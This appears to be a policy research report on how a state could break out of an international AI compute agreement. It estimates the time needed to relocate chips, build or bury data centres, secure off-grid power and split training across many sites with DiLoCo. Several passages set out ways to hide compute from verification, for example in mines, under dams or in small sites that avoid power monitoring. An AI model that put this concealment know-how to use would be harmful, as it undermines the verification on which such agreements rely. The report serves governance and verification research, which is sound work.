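The last column adds ten days for the first racks' journey and the final tests. If an agreement banned only the removal of chips, and the state had legally prepared its new site beforehand, an open breakout with a cluster of this size would take roughly three to nine weeks. Larger clusters take longer unless the state has more crews. Reinstalling the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Colossus 2 had in June 2026 would take more than four months at 45 racks a day, and the new site would need nearly a gigawatt.

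### Preparing the building takes longer

According to the same NVIDIA announcement, building all of Colossus 1 took 122 days. If that count also stopped when training began, the first rack arrived after 103 days. Getting the building, power and cooling ready would then have taken about five-sixths of the time, even in the fastest large build of its period.

The 122-day figure comes from companies with a reason to boast. Kennedy repeats it in *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, a tour that the server maker Supermicro sponsored. Epoch AI's dates roughly support the figure. Crews added a road to the site on 24 April 2024, and 100,000 chips were online 131 days later. But xAI had moved into an Electrolux appliance factory that already had walls, a roof and a floor, although Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, describe the cluster as "erected from scratch".

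The build time reported for Colossus 2 depends on which date counts as the start. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI in February 2026, told investors that it brought the first cluster there online in 91 days, compared with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site, according to *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue*. Satellite images show crews clearing land on 28 February 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the first chips were running by about 19 October, 233 days later. The company presumably began counting in July, after almost five months of groundwork.

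Chinese builders have been slower than xAI, at least on commercial projects. *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the Galaxy campus delivered its first 120 megawatts in a year. The first building at Huawei's Horinger campus, which began as bare land, took 20 months.

| Site | Starting point | Time to first large block | Size of that block |
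|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Empty factory | 131 days (company: 122) | 100,000 H100-equivalents, 139 MW |
| Colossus 2 | Land beside an existing building | 233 days (company: 91) | 278,000 H100-equivalents, 239 MW |
| Galaxy campus | New campus | About 1 year | 120 MW |
| Huawei Horinger, Building 1 | Bare land | 612 days | 19,000 H100-equivalents, 42 MW |

GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that sites that reach a full gigawatt take between just over a year and 3.6 years to do so. Epoch AI assumes that a building with its roof already on needs another 150 days for the interior, racks and network before it can operate. For Horinger, it allows only three months to install servers in a structurally complete building. Both of Epoch AI's figures are rules of thumb, but they fit the 103 days at Memphis reasonably well.

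The building seems to matter least. neonvagabond.xyz's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* recounts that Meta is putting chips into tents in Ohio, and that satellite images showed all five structures standing well before the company expected to finish the project. Cooling is harder to improvise. By September 2025 xAI had installed 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, enough for about 200 megawatts. The 550-rack cluster would need around 55 similar chillers, and if each filled a lorry, they would take as many lorries to move as the chips.

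Even changing the cooling at a working site can be disruptive. When xAI began replacing the chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers in September 2025, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the computing power in use by about a quarter, and did not restore it until November. For buildings without a cooling tower or water supply, Supermicro (2025) offers units that pass heat from the liquid coolant to the room's air. Each handles 180 or 240 kilowatts, so the cluster would need about 280 to 370 of them. The state would still have to move the hot air out of the building.

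### Data centres in boxes

A modular data centre arrives in sections with the wiring, pipes, cooling equipment and sometimes the racks already fitted. In the containerised kind, the sections are shipping containers or boxes of similar size. A state with enough of these sections could skip much of the interior work, so their capacity matters for breakout time.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that a 12-metre container can hold 100 H100-equivalents with no noticeable cooling outside. The estimate assumes about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent and is based on a 2018 datasheet for a Vertiv product with two to six air-conditioning units inside and condensers outdoors. It needs updating, because a single GB300 rack now holds 182 H100-equivalents.

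A container of that length has room for a six-metre row of ten racks and one of Supermicro's 1.3-megawatt cooling units. The racks would hold about 1,800 H100-equivalents, weigh about 15 tonnes and draw 1.35 megawatts. This layout ignores transformers and the space a technician needs behind the racks, so a real product might hold half as many H100-equivalents, which would still be around nine times the published estimate.

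The older figure of 100 kilowatts still holds for a container that has to pass as ordinary. That supply can't run even one GB300 rack at full power. It can run seven air-cooled servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, which together equal about 126 H100s by the ratings in Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026). To fit far more computing power in one container, the owner has to bring in a megawatt of electricity and place large coolers beside it. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Vertiv and Schneider Electric both use air-cooled chillers in their one-megawatt designs. The cluster would need 55 ten-rack containers or a thousand of the 2018 kind.

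Products on sale in 2026 are often larger than one container. Compute Forecast's *VCI Global Galatron* (2026) describes a modular system that starts with a five-megawatt installation of B300-class chips, the type in GB300 racks. If the racks used all five megawatts, the installation would hold 37 of them, or about 6,700 H100-equivalents, and the cluster would need 15 such installations. The article covers a product announcement and gives no evidence of how fast anyone has delivered such a system.

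Ordering modular data centres after a breakout had begun would save little time. The manufacturer Giga tells customers to expect about a month of design, followed by factory work from the second month to the sixth. Even this vendor timetable is longer than xAI took to refit a factory. *Beyond Modular* (Vincent, 2026) lists new designs from Siemens, Nvidia, Vertiv and others that move more work off the building site, which should shorten the final stage on site. If the units were already in storage, crews might connect and test them in a few weeks, though that is a guess.

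A container still needs level ground, a fibre-optic link, somewhere to send its heat and a live power supply. Compute Forecast's *Containerized Data Centers Could Give AI Its Biggest Shortcut* (2026), an opinion piece in favour of containers, starts by complaining that chips are often ready to run before the infrastructure around them is finished. Containers solve this problem for the infrastructure inside them, but someone still has to bring 100 megawatts of power to the site.

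### Power without waiting for the grid

A normal grid connection is far too slow for a state in a hurry. New transmission lines take about a decade, according to neonvagabond.xyz, and the Ohio utility that serves Meta's site had to pause all new data centre connections. Substations can be built much faster where lines already exist. gentic.news' *Colossus 1 & 2*, a page on a news aggregator, gives 97 days for a 150-megawatt substation at Memphis. But a substation that looks finished may not be working yet. Colossus 1's third substation looked complete in a September 2025 image, and Epoch AI could not confirm until February 2026 that cables connected it to the building.

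The quickest way around this is to take over a site that already has power. OpenAI's planned data centre at Lordstown, Ohio, will probably use the substation of the Foxconn factory there, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. A government could even close an aluminium smelter and use its electricity for the chips. Parshall counts around fifty industrial sites in the United States that use 150 megawatts or more on average, all in heavily documented industries. About half generate their own power. Any of them could supply the 550-rack cluster if the state was willing to lose the metal or chemicals made there.

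Otherwise a state can bring its own generators, as xAI did for Colossus 2 by putting gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Several were in place but not fully connected on 8 September 2025, and all looked connected by 19 October, so finishing the connections took six weeks at most. In spring 2026 the company added 19 portable turbines in two months, for a total of 46, according to a WIRED article reposted by traeai. The Colossus sites now have an off-grid 1.2-gigawatt gas plant, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*.

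These times apply to a buyer who has already found turbines. The backlog for new ones stretches into the early 2030s, and SpaceX's $805 million turbine contract runs to 2029. A state that needed 100 megawatts within weeks would have to already own mobile turbines, rent them or seize them. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* finds that even xAI has had to bring its chips online in stages because its power supply lagged.

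A training cluster's power draw can jump or drop within seconds as thousands of chips start and stop together, and batteries smooth out these swings for the turbines. xAI spent $506 million with Tesla in 2025, mostly on container-sized Megapack batteries, according to Electrek (2026). But batteries can't replace a generator for long. Running the cluster for one day takes 2,400 megawatt-hours, and a Megapack stores roughly four, so the state would need about 600 Megapacks, which is more than the number of racks it has.

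Fuel would then become the largest transport job of the move. Diesel generators produce about four kilowatt-hours per litre, so supplying 100 megawatts would burn 600,000 litres a day, enough to fill twenty tanker lorries. Within three days, the site would receive more tankers than the 55 lorries that had brought all the chips. Gas turbines that turn 35 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity would need about 650,000 cubic metres of gas a day, so in practice the site would have to be beside a large pipeline. Diesel could keep a cluster running for a week or two while crews finished a pipeline or grid connection, but a training run of several months would need one of those connections.

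## Moving compute underground

Rock protects buried chips from most weapons, but a cluster inside a mountain needs as much electricity as one in a factory, and all that energy has to be removed as heat. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states can't easily move frontier data centres underground because they are too large and give off too much heat. Yet Plan A includes a secret Chinese project that runs beneath a hydroelectric station. Whether the two views conflict depends mostly on how much computing power the state wants to bury.

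### The space for 100 megawatts

The 550 racks of the 100,000 H100-equivalent cluster would cover only 350 square metres, so most of an underground site would hold other things. With aisles, the racks might take 3,000 square metres. Transformers, switchgear and batteries might need another 4,000, and pumps, heat exchangers, spare parts and workshops 3,000. Halls with this 10,000 square metres of floor and 8-metre ceilings would have a volume of 80,000 cubic metres. Access tunnels might add 20,000, for a total of about 100,000 cubic metres per 100 megawatts, the volume of a cube 46 metres on a side.

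These areas are guesses, and a roomier layout could easily double them. They also assume that the chillers or cooling towers stay outside.

### Data centres already underground

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, has a data centre partly inside a 100-metre-high hill in Guizhou, a mountainous province in south-western China. The company carved more than 30,000 square metres of tunnels into the hill, using some natural caves, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Tencent plans huge bomb shelter data center in Guizhou*. The five entrances are each about 15 metres high and divided into two floors. South China Morning Post's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* reports that construction began in June 2017 and that the gates meet the highest standards of civil air defence. Trial operation started on 28 May 2018, according to TechNode's *Tencent to store its most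 valuable data in Guizhou* (2018). The work therefore took about 11 months, but it isn't clear how many servers were running by then.

Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) calls the site China's first cavern data centre and gives its capacity as 300,000 servers, but only 50,000 of those are in the tunnels. If they are ordinary servers drawing 300 to 500 watts each, they would need 15 to 25 megawatts. This is a guess, because Tencent's figures cover floor space and servers but not power. Guizhou has dozens of other data centres, according to AFP's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), and Huawei's largest is above ground in a complex of European-style buildings.

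Commercial data centers in old mines have grown in small steps. Cavern has rented out underground space near Kansas City since 2007. Its newest section had 2.5 megawatts of capacity when Data Center Knowledge's *Cavern Doubles Size of Underground Data Center Near Kansas City* appeared, and the whole site could reach 50 megawatts. Norway's Lefdal Mine Datacenter opened in 2017 in a former olivine mine and uses cold water from the fjord beside it. Its operator has advertised that it could eventually reach more than 200 megawatts, so at least one company thinks a mine can hold a cluster larger than the 550-rack example.

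The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have an average capacity of nearly 160 megawatts for computing equipment alone, and the largest exceed 1,000. Tencent's tunnels would rank near the bottom of that list by power, but they have ample floor space. At 10,000 square metres per cluster, they could hold three clusters of 550 racks. To run them, Tencent would have to bring in more than ten times as much electricity as its servers probably use now, and remove the resulting heat.

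### Digging a site or converting one

Crews usually tunnel through hard rock by drilling and blasting. They drill a pattern of holes in the rock face, pack them with explosive, detonate it and wait for the fumes to clear. Then they remove the rubble, bolt the freshly exposed rock and spray it with concrete before starting the next round. Each round typically advances the tunnel three to five metres, and a crew can complete one or two rounds a day. In a tunnel 10 metres wide and 8 metres high, an advance of 4 to 5 metres a day removes 320 to 400 cubic metres of rock.

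Large projects go faster because several crews can work at once. At Gjøvik, in Norway, builders blasted out about 140,000 cubic metres in nine months, or roughly 500 cubic metres a day, to make an ice hockey hall for the 1994 Winter Olympics. Tencent may have dug faster. Its tunnels have a volume of 225,000 to 450,000 cubic metres, depending on whether the published floor area counts both levels. If digging took eight of the eleven months, the average was 900 to 1,900 cubic metres a day, though any space that was already natural cave would lower that figure.

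A separate crew can dig from each entrance, so a state in a hurry would want several. More entrances would also make the finished site harder for an attacker to seal. But each entrance needs a road and somewhere to dump the rock, and satellites can photograph both.

For the 100-megawatt cluster, the two paths look roughly like this.

| Step | New excavation | Existing mine or tunnel | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
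| Survey, roads and entrances | 1–2 months | None | Guess |
| 300 metres of access tunnel | 2–2.5 months | None | Calculated at 4–5 metres a day |
| 80,000 m³ of halls | 3–5 months | None | Calculated at 500–1,000 m³ a day |
| Rock support, drainage and floors | 1–2 months | 1–3 months | Guess, with the 11 weeks at Porta Westfalica as a guide |
| Power, cooling, racks and network | 4–5 months | 4–5 months | Colossus 1 and Epoch AI's 150-day rule of thumb |
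| Total | 11–17 months | 5–8 months | |

The last step is the most likely to overrun. Epoch AI bases its 150-day figure on ordinary buildings, where crews can bring in equipment through several doors at once and put chillers next to the building. In a mine, everything might have to come through one or two tunnels that crews also need for pipes and cables. The totals also assume that enough power already reaches the hill. If it doesn't, waiting for power could easily take longer than digging.

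Even so, building underground doesn't have to take much longer than ordinary construction. Epoch AI estimates 14 months from clearing the land to full operation for a building at one above-ground campus. A state that dug quickly could match that, though 14 months is still far longer than the 122 days reported for Colossus 1, which was set up in an empty factory.

Existing underground spaces vary in how suitable they are. A dry limestone mine with wide, level rooms could be close to ready, but a coal mine may be narrow, wet and full of gas. Road and railway tunnels have good access but are often too narrow for racks, pipes and a passing forklift. Many military bunkers are strong enough but much too small. The 5–8 months apply to a good site, and a country with many mines can pick the best ones.

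A rival would have most of a year to notice a new excavation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes using existing geophysical methods to look for such digging. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state that hardened its AI sites despite warnings and offers to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions and give others grounds to act. But if the state has already converted a mine, connected the power and tested the cooling, all within the rules, it only has to move the chips, which takes three to nine weeks.

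### What rock leaves exposed

Thick rock protects chips from blast, fragments and nearly all conventional bombs, but much of what keeps them running has to stay outside, including the substation and power lines. Carrying away 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2.4 cubic metres of water a second if the water warms by 10°C, so the site needs pipes more than a metre across and a river, lake or bank of cooling towers outside. If the flow stops, the chips have to shut down within minutes. Cutting the fibre-optic cable would do less harm, because a cluster that trains a model without help from other sites needs little outside data.

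A state could move more of this equipment underground. A month's diesel for 100 megawatts is 18 million litres, which would fit in a cavern of 18,000 cubic metres, less than a fifth of the space already needed for the cluster. Running generators underground is harder because they turn only about 40 per cent of the fuel's energy into electricity, so they would add some 150 megawatts of heat to the chips' 100. They would also need large air and exhaust shafts, which an attacker could block.

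People also have to get in to make repairs. Over 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, as Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser recount in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have one every half-hour. Software can restart the work after many of these, but someone has to replace failed parts and clean or reseat the optical connectors. If an attacker buried the entrances but left the power on, the cluster might keep running for a while with fewer and fewer working machines. Because of this need for repairs, Teague and colleagues consider mines an easier hiding place than the seabed, where replacing one chip in present designs means raising a whole sealed pod.

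### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

No one has bombed an underground AI site, but in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's underground uranium enrichment plants. These plants use thousands of centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas very fast to concentrate the part useful for reactors or weapons.

Israel's first strikes on Natanz, on 13 June, destroyed the substation and back-up generators that supplied the buried halls. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, said the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges, though he had no sign at that point of a direct hit on the halls. Israel also appears to have used ground-penetrating weapons on the halls, and the IAEA called the strikes on them "seriously damaging", according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment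 of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* (2025). The United States joined the attacks on 22 June with the GBU-57, a 13.6-tonne bomb that burrows into the ground before it explodes. At least one left a hole directly above a buried hall at Natanz.

Fordow was a harder target because its halls lie about 90 metres under a mountain. Tencent's hill is only 100 metres high, so tunnels 15 metres high at its base would have at most 85 metres of rock above them, and much less near the entrances. Satellite images in the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 29, 2025* (2025) show that the bombs at Fordow fell in two clusters on the ventilation shafts. Israel hit the access roads the next day. The third target was Esfahan, which Israel had already struck several times. The IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) reports extensive additional damage there after the American attack,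 and Dawn's *Underground damage at Iranian nuclear sites cannot be assessed* (2025) reports that some of the tunnel entrances also appeared to have been hit.

Right after the American strikes, Grossi told the UN Security Council that nobody, including his own agency, could assess the damage underground at Fordow. An early Pentagon assessment reportedly found that the damage wasn't significant, while Israeli officials thought it was, according to Latin Times. Four days after the bombing, without an inspection, Grossi concluded that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer operational. He inferred this from the power of the bombs and the centrifuges' extreme sensitivity to vibration, according to Ynet's *IAEA chief*. In the interview that The Hill's *UN watchdog* (2025) covers, he said "annihilated" was too strong a word but the damage was enormous, and that someone would have to go to the site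 to learn more.

That was difficult because the fighting had interrupted inspections and Iran's parliament had just voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. The attack had damaged the plants, but it had also deprived outsiders of their best source of information about them. The agency could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a stock small enough to move by road.

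Iran began work on the sites almost at once. By 27 June it had filled in a bomb crater at Natanz. According to RFE/RL, cranes and workers were at Fordow on 29 June, and two new paths led to the damaged shafts. Grossi thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran was slower at Esfahan, where the strikes had destroyed tunnel entrances and ventilation. By September it had restored limited access through at least one entrance, Iran International reported, citing the Institute for Science and International Security. The institute thought the tunnels contained a new enrichment plant that did not look ready to operate. The IAEA had planned to visit the plant on 13 June but cancelled when the attacks began that day.

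An AI cluster would be easier to disable than Fordow's centrifuges by cutting its power, but harder to disable by shock. The centrifuges needed a few megawatts at most, which a handful of diesel generators could supply. The cluster needs 100 megawatts and can't run for long without a large outside supply. But chips have no fast-spinning parts, so Grossi's reasoning about vibration doesn't apply to them. A shock might break coolant pipes and optical connectors yet leave most of the chips usable, and the attacker would have no good way to find out whether they had survived.

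Attacking the power supply avoids some of that doubt, because satellite images can show a burnt-out substation and crews bringing in a new transformer. A rival could let the repairs proceed and strike again just before they were finished. But it would have to be willing to do this for months or years, and the chips would survive. An agreement meant to rest on each side's ability to destroy the other's compute would then depend on repeated bombing.

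### A project under a dam

Plan A's secret project has 500,000 H100-equivalents, five times as many as the example cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten's count makes that number of chips at least conceivable. They can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to an owner and expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

One of the campuses in Epoch AI's directory will run 231,000 H100-equivalents on 203 megawatts of computing equipment. At that ratio, the secret project needs about 440 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 50 per cent, which brings the total to 530 to 660 megawatts. Huawei's less efficient chips could push the total past a gigawatt.

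Few dams could spare that much. Yangqu, a 180-metre dam on the Tibetan plateau, has a planned output of nearly 5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's robot-built 3D-printed dam ready in 2 years*. That averages 570 megawatts, so the project would use roughly all of it, and someone would have to explain why Henan province wasn't receiving its electricity. The same amount could be diverted much less conspicuously from Baihetan, a 16-gigawatt dam on the Jinsha River.

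Large dams are also good cover for digging. At 100,000 cubic metres per 100 megawatts, the project needs 530,000 to 660,000 cubic metres of space. Each of Baihetan's two underground machine halls is more than 430 metres long and almost 90 metres high, and holds roughly a million cubic metres. Those halls are full of turbines and generators, so the state would probably have to dig new ones, but it would already have the roads, the crews and a plausible reason for the rubble. Excavation at 1,000 to 2,000 cubic metres a day would take 9 to 22 months. With preparation, fitting-out and the installation of about 2,750 modern racks, the whole project might take one and a half to three and a half years. A cautious team that brought in two racks a day would need almost four years for the racks alone.

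Even so, the digging would delay the project less than its shortage of chips would. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the shortage would keep the project from a decisive advantage for a decade or more.

A dam also solves much of the exposure problem. Where the generators are inside the mountain, the cables to the chips can stay underground, and tunnels carry cooling water from the river. An attacker could then target only the entrances, the water intakes and outlets, and the dam itself. Breaching the dam could drown thousands of people downstream, and many governments would be reluctant to do that even if they thought the chips were a mortal threat.

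Hendrycks and Khoja are therefore right about heat for most sites but only partly right about size. A state with a suitable hill and a strong power supply could bury 100,000 H100-equivalents in about a year, or sooner in a good mine. Burying a leading site is a much bigger job, since Colossus 2 needs nearly a gigawatt and thus about a million cubic metres of space, and its successors will be larger. If the largest site's computing power keeps doubling every seven months, a state that spends 14 months burying a copy of today's largest site will finish with a quarter of the new leader's computing power. An agreement that slowed the growth of visible sites would narrow that gap.

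## Spreading one training run over many sites

A state that can't bury a leading site might divide it instead. The 100-megawatt example cluster would fit in about fifty halls of two megawatts each, and it is much easier to find buildings that can supply two megawatts than one that can supply a hundred. Until recently, the divided chips could not have trained a large model together because they could not exchange data fast enough over ordinary long-distance links. Methods published since 2023 remove much of that obstacle, but they make training slower, especially when the sites are many and small.

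### Why ordinary training keeps its chips together

In ordinary training, many groups of chips hold identical copies of the model and work on different text at the same time. At every step, each group computes a gradient, which is a list of proposed adjustments, one for each weight. The groups average their gradients and apply the same adjustment, so the copies stay identical. No group can start the next step until the averaging is finished.

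During training, chips in modern data centres exchange data over links of 400 gigabits a second or more (Rahman, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, 2026). An ordinary internet connection is far too slow for this. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers a model with 671 billion weights and an upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Each exchange would take about eight days, and the run needs some 235,000 of them, so training would take about 5,000 years.

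### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, lets each site work alone for most of the time. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a loop that runs as follows for *k* sites:

1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Site *i* trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data and ends with the weights θᵢ.
3. The site works out its combined update, Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ.
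4. The sites, or a central server, average the updates: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / *k*.
5. A second optimiser applies the average with momentum, which carries over part of the earlier updates. In the usual form, *v* becomes μ*v* + Δ, and θ then becomes θ − α(Δ + μ*v*), where μ and α are fixed settings.
6. Every site replaces its copy with the new θ and begins again.

The Google DeepMind team tested this with eight groups of chips, a model of 150 million weights and an exchange every 500 steps. The trained model predicted text slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same data and computing power. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 made the error measure only 2.9 per cent worse. Those models were thousands of times smaller than today's largest, so the tests showed that the idea worked but gave little evidence of how large the penalty would be at full scale.

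Later methods also shrink the updates. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. Sending all 4,096 at full precision, or 32 bits each, would have taken 146 times as much data. Each site stored most of what it left out and added it to the next update.

The model had 72.7 billion weights, and the sites took 20 minutes to complete each round of 30 steps. Those figures give the following upload traffic for one site.

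| Method | Data per upload | Time between uploads | Average upload speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 291 gigabytes | 40 seconds | 58 gigabits a second |
| DiLoCo, 30 steps | 291 gigabytes | 20 minutes | 1.9 gigabits a second |
| DiLoCo with compression | 2 gigabytes | 20 minutes | 13 megabits a second |

Downloads were larger than uploads because each site fetched every other site's update. With 20 sites, each would download about 38 gigabytes a round, or about 250 megabits a second on average. A network of hundreds of sites would need servers to merge the updates before sites downloaded them. Lidin and his co-authors report that each exchange took 70 seconds with uploads limited to 110 megabits a second. Uploading a 2-gigabyte update at that speed would take about 145 seconds, so the real connections were probably faster than the stated limit.

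### The largest runs so far

Companies already train across several large campuses. Google used more than one data centre for its first Gemini model, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that nobody outside the company knows how many it used or how far apart they were. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that several frontier models combined chips from different data centres. AIgazine describes a demonstration in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-weight model across data centres 1,000 kilometres apart without meaningful loss.

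Newer training software needs much less bandwidth between sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. In Google's comparison tests, models trained the new way averaged 64.1 per cent on benchmarks, and conventionally trained models averaged 64.4 per cent. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* argues that companies could go much further and run smaller data centres in different grid regions as a single cluster. Its worked example connects 23 large sites with a total power capacity of 10 gigawatts.

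Runs over many small sites are far behind. Analysts compare runs by the total number of arithmetic operations in training, abbreviated FLOP.

| Run | Sites | Weights | Total compute (FLOP) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google test | 4 regions | 12 billion | Not published | Over 20 times faster than conventional methods |
| Nvidia demonstration | Large data centres 1,000 km apart | 340 billion | Not published | No meaningful loss |
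| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 small sites | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience | Small sites | 40 billion | About 3 × 10²³ (calculated) | Not published |
| Covenant-72B | About 17 small sites at a time | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Orion-100B | Scattered single chips | 100 billion | Early run | About 65% of data-centre speed |

Covenant-72B was the largest published DiLoCo run when Rahman wrote in May 2026. Orion-100B has more weights, but Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, presents it as an early run and reports the developer's own figures. 0G, another developer, has tested a training framework on 107 billion weights without producing a finished model. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported that Covenant's former network had announced plans for a model with a trillion weights.

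Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest decentralised run at about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. That is right for Covenant-72B if the frontier is Grok 4, a mid-2025 model whose training took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Epoch AI's comparison implies. Against Epoch AI's lower estimate for GPT-5, the share is 0.7 per cent. But Epoch AI finds frontier runs grow about fivefold a year. If that continued, a frontier run in late 2026 would be about ten times as large as Grok 4's, and Covenant-72B would be nearer 0.01 per cent of it.

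The 0.1 per cent figure is a poor guide to what a state could do. Each Covenant site had at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, or about 18 H100-equivalents, so a typical round used about 300 H100-equivalents, less than two of Nvidia's newest racks provide. The run was small mainly because its volunteers had few chips, whereas a state breaking an agreement would already own a large cluster. The figure also leaves out training runs across company campuses, which have produced frontier models.

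### What distance costs in simulations

Time spent computing is only part of efficiency, because copies that train apart drift in different directions and their average is less useful than a single shared update. Rahman's simulator estimates the combined loss. It multiplies the operations performed by an efficiency factor

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act.

The first term, η_H, accounts for the long gaps between exchanges, which cause a loss of 2 to 10 per cent. Compression, η_comp, causes a loss of about 1 per cent. The replica term, η_rep, accounts for drift between copies of the model. It usually has the largest effect, falling from 0.90 to 0.15 as the number of copies grows. The last term applies only when several sites share one copy of the model and have to pass intermediate results to each other.

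Limited memory at each site adds a separate penalty, χ. In the basic method every site holds the whole model, so small sites limit the model's size. The state can keep training a model that is too small, but each further operation improves it less. In Rahman's harshest case, each site has 16 H100-equivalents and a 100-megabit connection, and the state has two years to train. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes 34 sites and $31 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion of hardware, and the resulting model is only as good as one trained in a single data centre with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

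Faster connections lower the hardware cost up to a point. For a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the hardware costs $2.8 billion at 10 megabits a second, $31 million at 100 megabits and $13 million at a gigabit. The signal's travel time hardly matters, because sending the data takes so much longer.

Parshall used a modified version of the simulator to calculate how many sites would be needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in two years with gigabit connections.

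| H100 chips per site | Sites with no penalty for distance | Sites with as much memory as needed | Sites with 80 gigabytes a chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,235 | 1,313 | 33,838 |
| 128 | 155 | 174 | 193 |
| 2,048 | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The memory limit multiplies the number of sites by 26 when each site has 16 chips, but the whole penalty is only about a fifth when each has 2,048. A state has little reason to use tiny sites unless it expects its rival to find the larger ones, for example through their power use.

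The estimates for small sites are very uncertain. Parshall estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 298 sites, while Rahman estimates 4,706 with the same chips and memory. Parshall assumes connections ten times faster and a milder penalty for drift. Both estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion weights, so the results for hundreds of sites are extrapolations.

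The estimates span a narrower range for a few dozen larger sites. On Parshall's assumptions, 100,000 H100s in one place could perform 10²⁷ operations in about five months. If the state split them among 49 sites of about 2,000 chips and the penalty stayed at a fifth, the same result would take six months. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Extending that trend to 49 sites gives ten months.

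### Reinforcement learning and AI agents

Those figures are for pretraining, the first and most communication-heavy stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Most of the computation goes into generating attempts, which can happen far from the chips that update the weights.

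INTELLECT-2, the largest decentralised run of this kind by late 2025, used more than 800 groups of chips to generate attempts for a 32-billion-weight model. Epoch AI reports that the generating network used four times as much computing power as the training chips, so about 80 per cent of the computing could be done far from them. The scattered chips could use weights that were typically two to five updates old, which left time for new ones to arrive. At 16 bits a weight, the model is 64 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to send at a gigabit a second, or an hour and a half at 100 megabits a second. INTELLECT-2's developer ran the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in one place, so distance was presumably still a disadvantage.

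Finished models are even easier to run across many sites. Agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) exchange mostly text. A site producing 100,000 tokens (short pieces of words) a second, at four bytes each, would send about 3 megabits a second. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests capping a site's outside connection at a level that allows this kind of traffic but blocks training updates. Such a cap would do little to stop a state that already had a capable model from running thousands of copies of it to do AI research.

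This works only if each site can hold a complete model. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, so a trillion-weight model stored at 8 bits a weight would just fit. Splitting one model across distant computers is much slower. BigScience's *Petals*, which does this with volunteers' home machines, produces at most six tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model.

### How long the switch takes

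A state could switch to DiLoCo in the middle of a run, so it would not have to throw away a half-trained model. Douillard and colleagues trained some models conventionally for up to 48,000 of 88,000 steps before switching. The models' predictions briefly got worse and then recovered. These models were small, however, so the evidence is weak.

Google's software already does most of what a state would need. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of DiLoCo in which the sites no longer wait for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. Sites can drop out, rejoin or use different types of chip. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, eight separate groups kept 88 per cent of the machine time useful,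 compared with 58 per cent for a conventional run. This efficiency gives Google good commercial reasons to develop software that would also help in a breakout.

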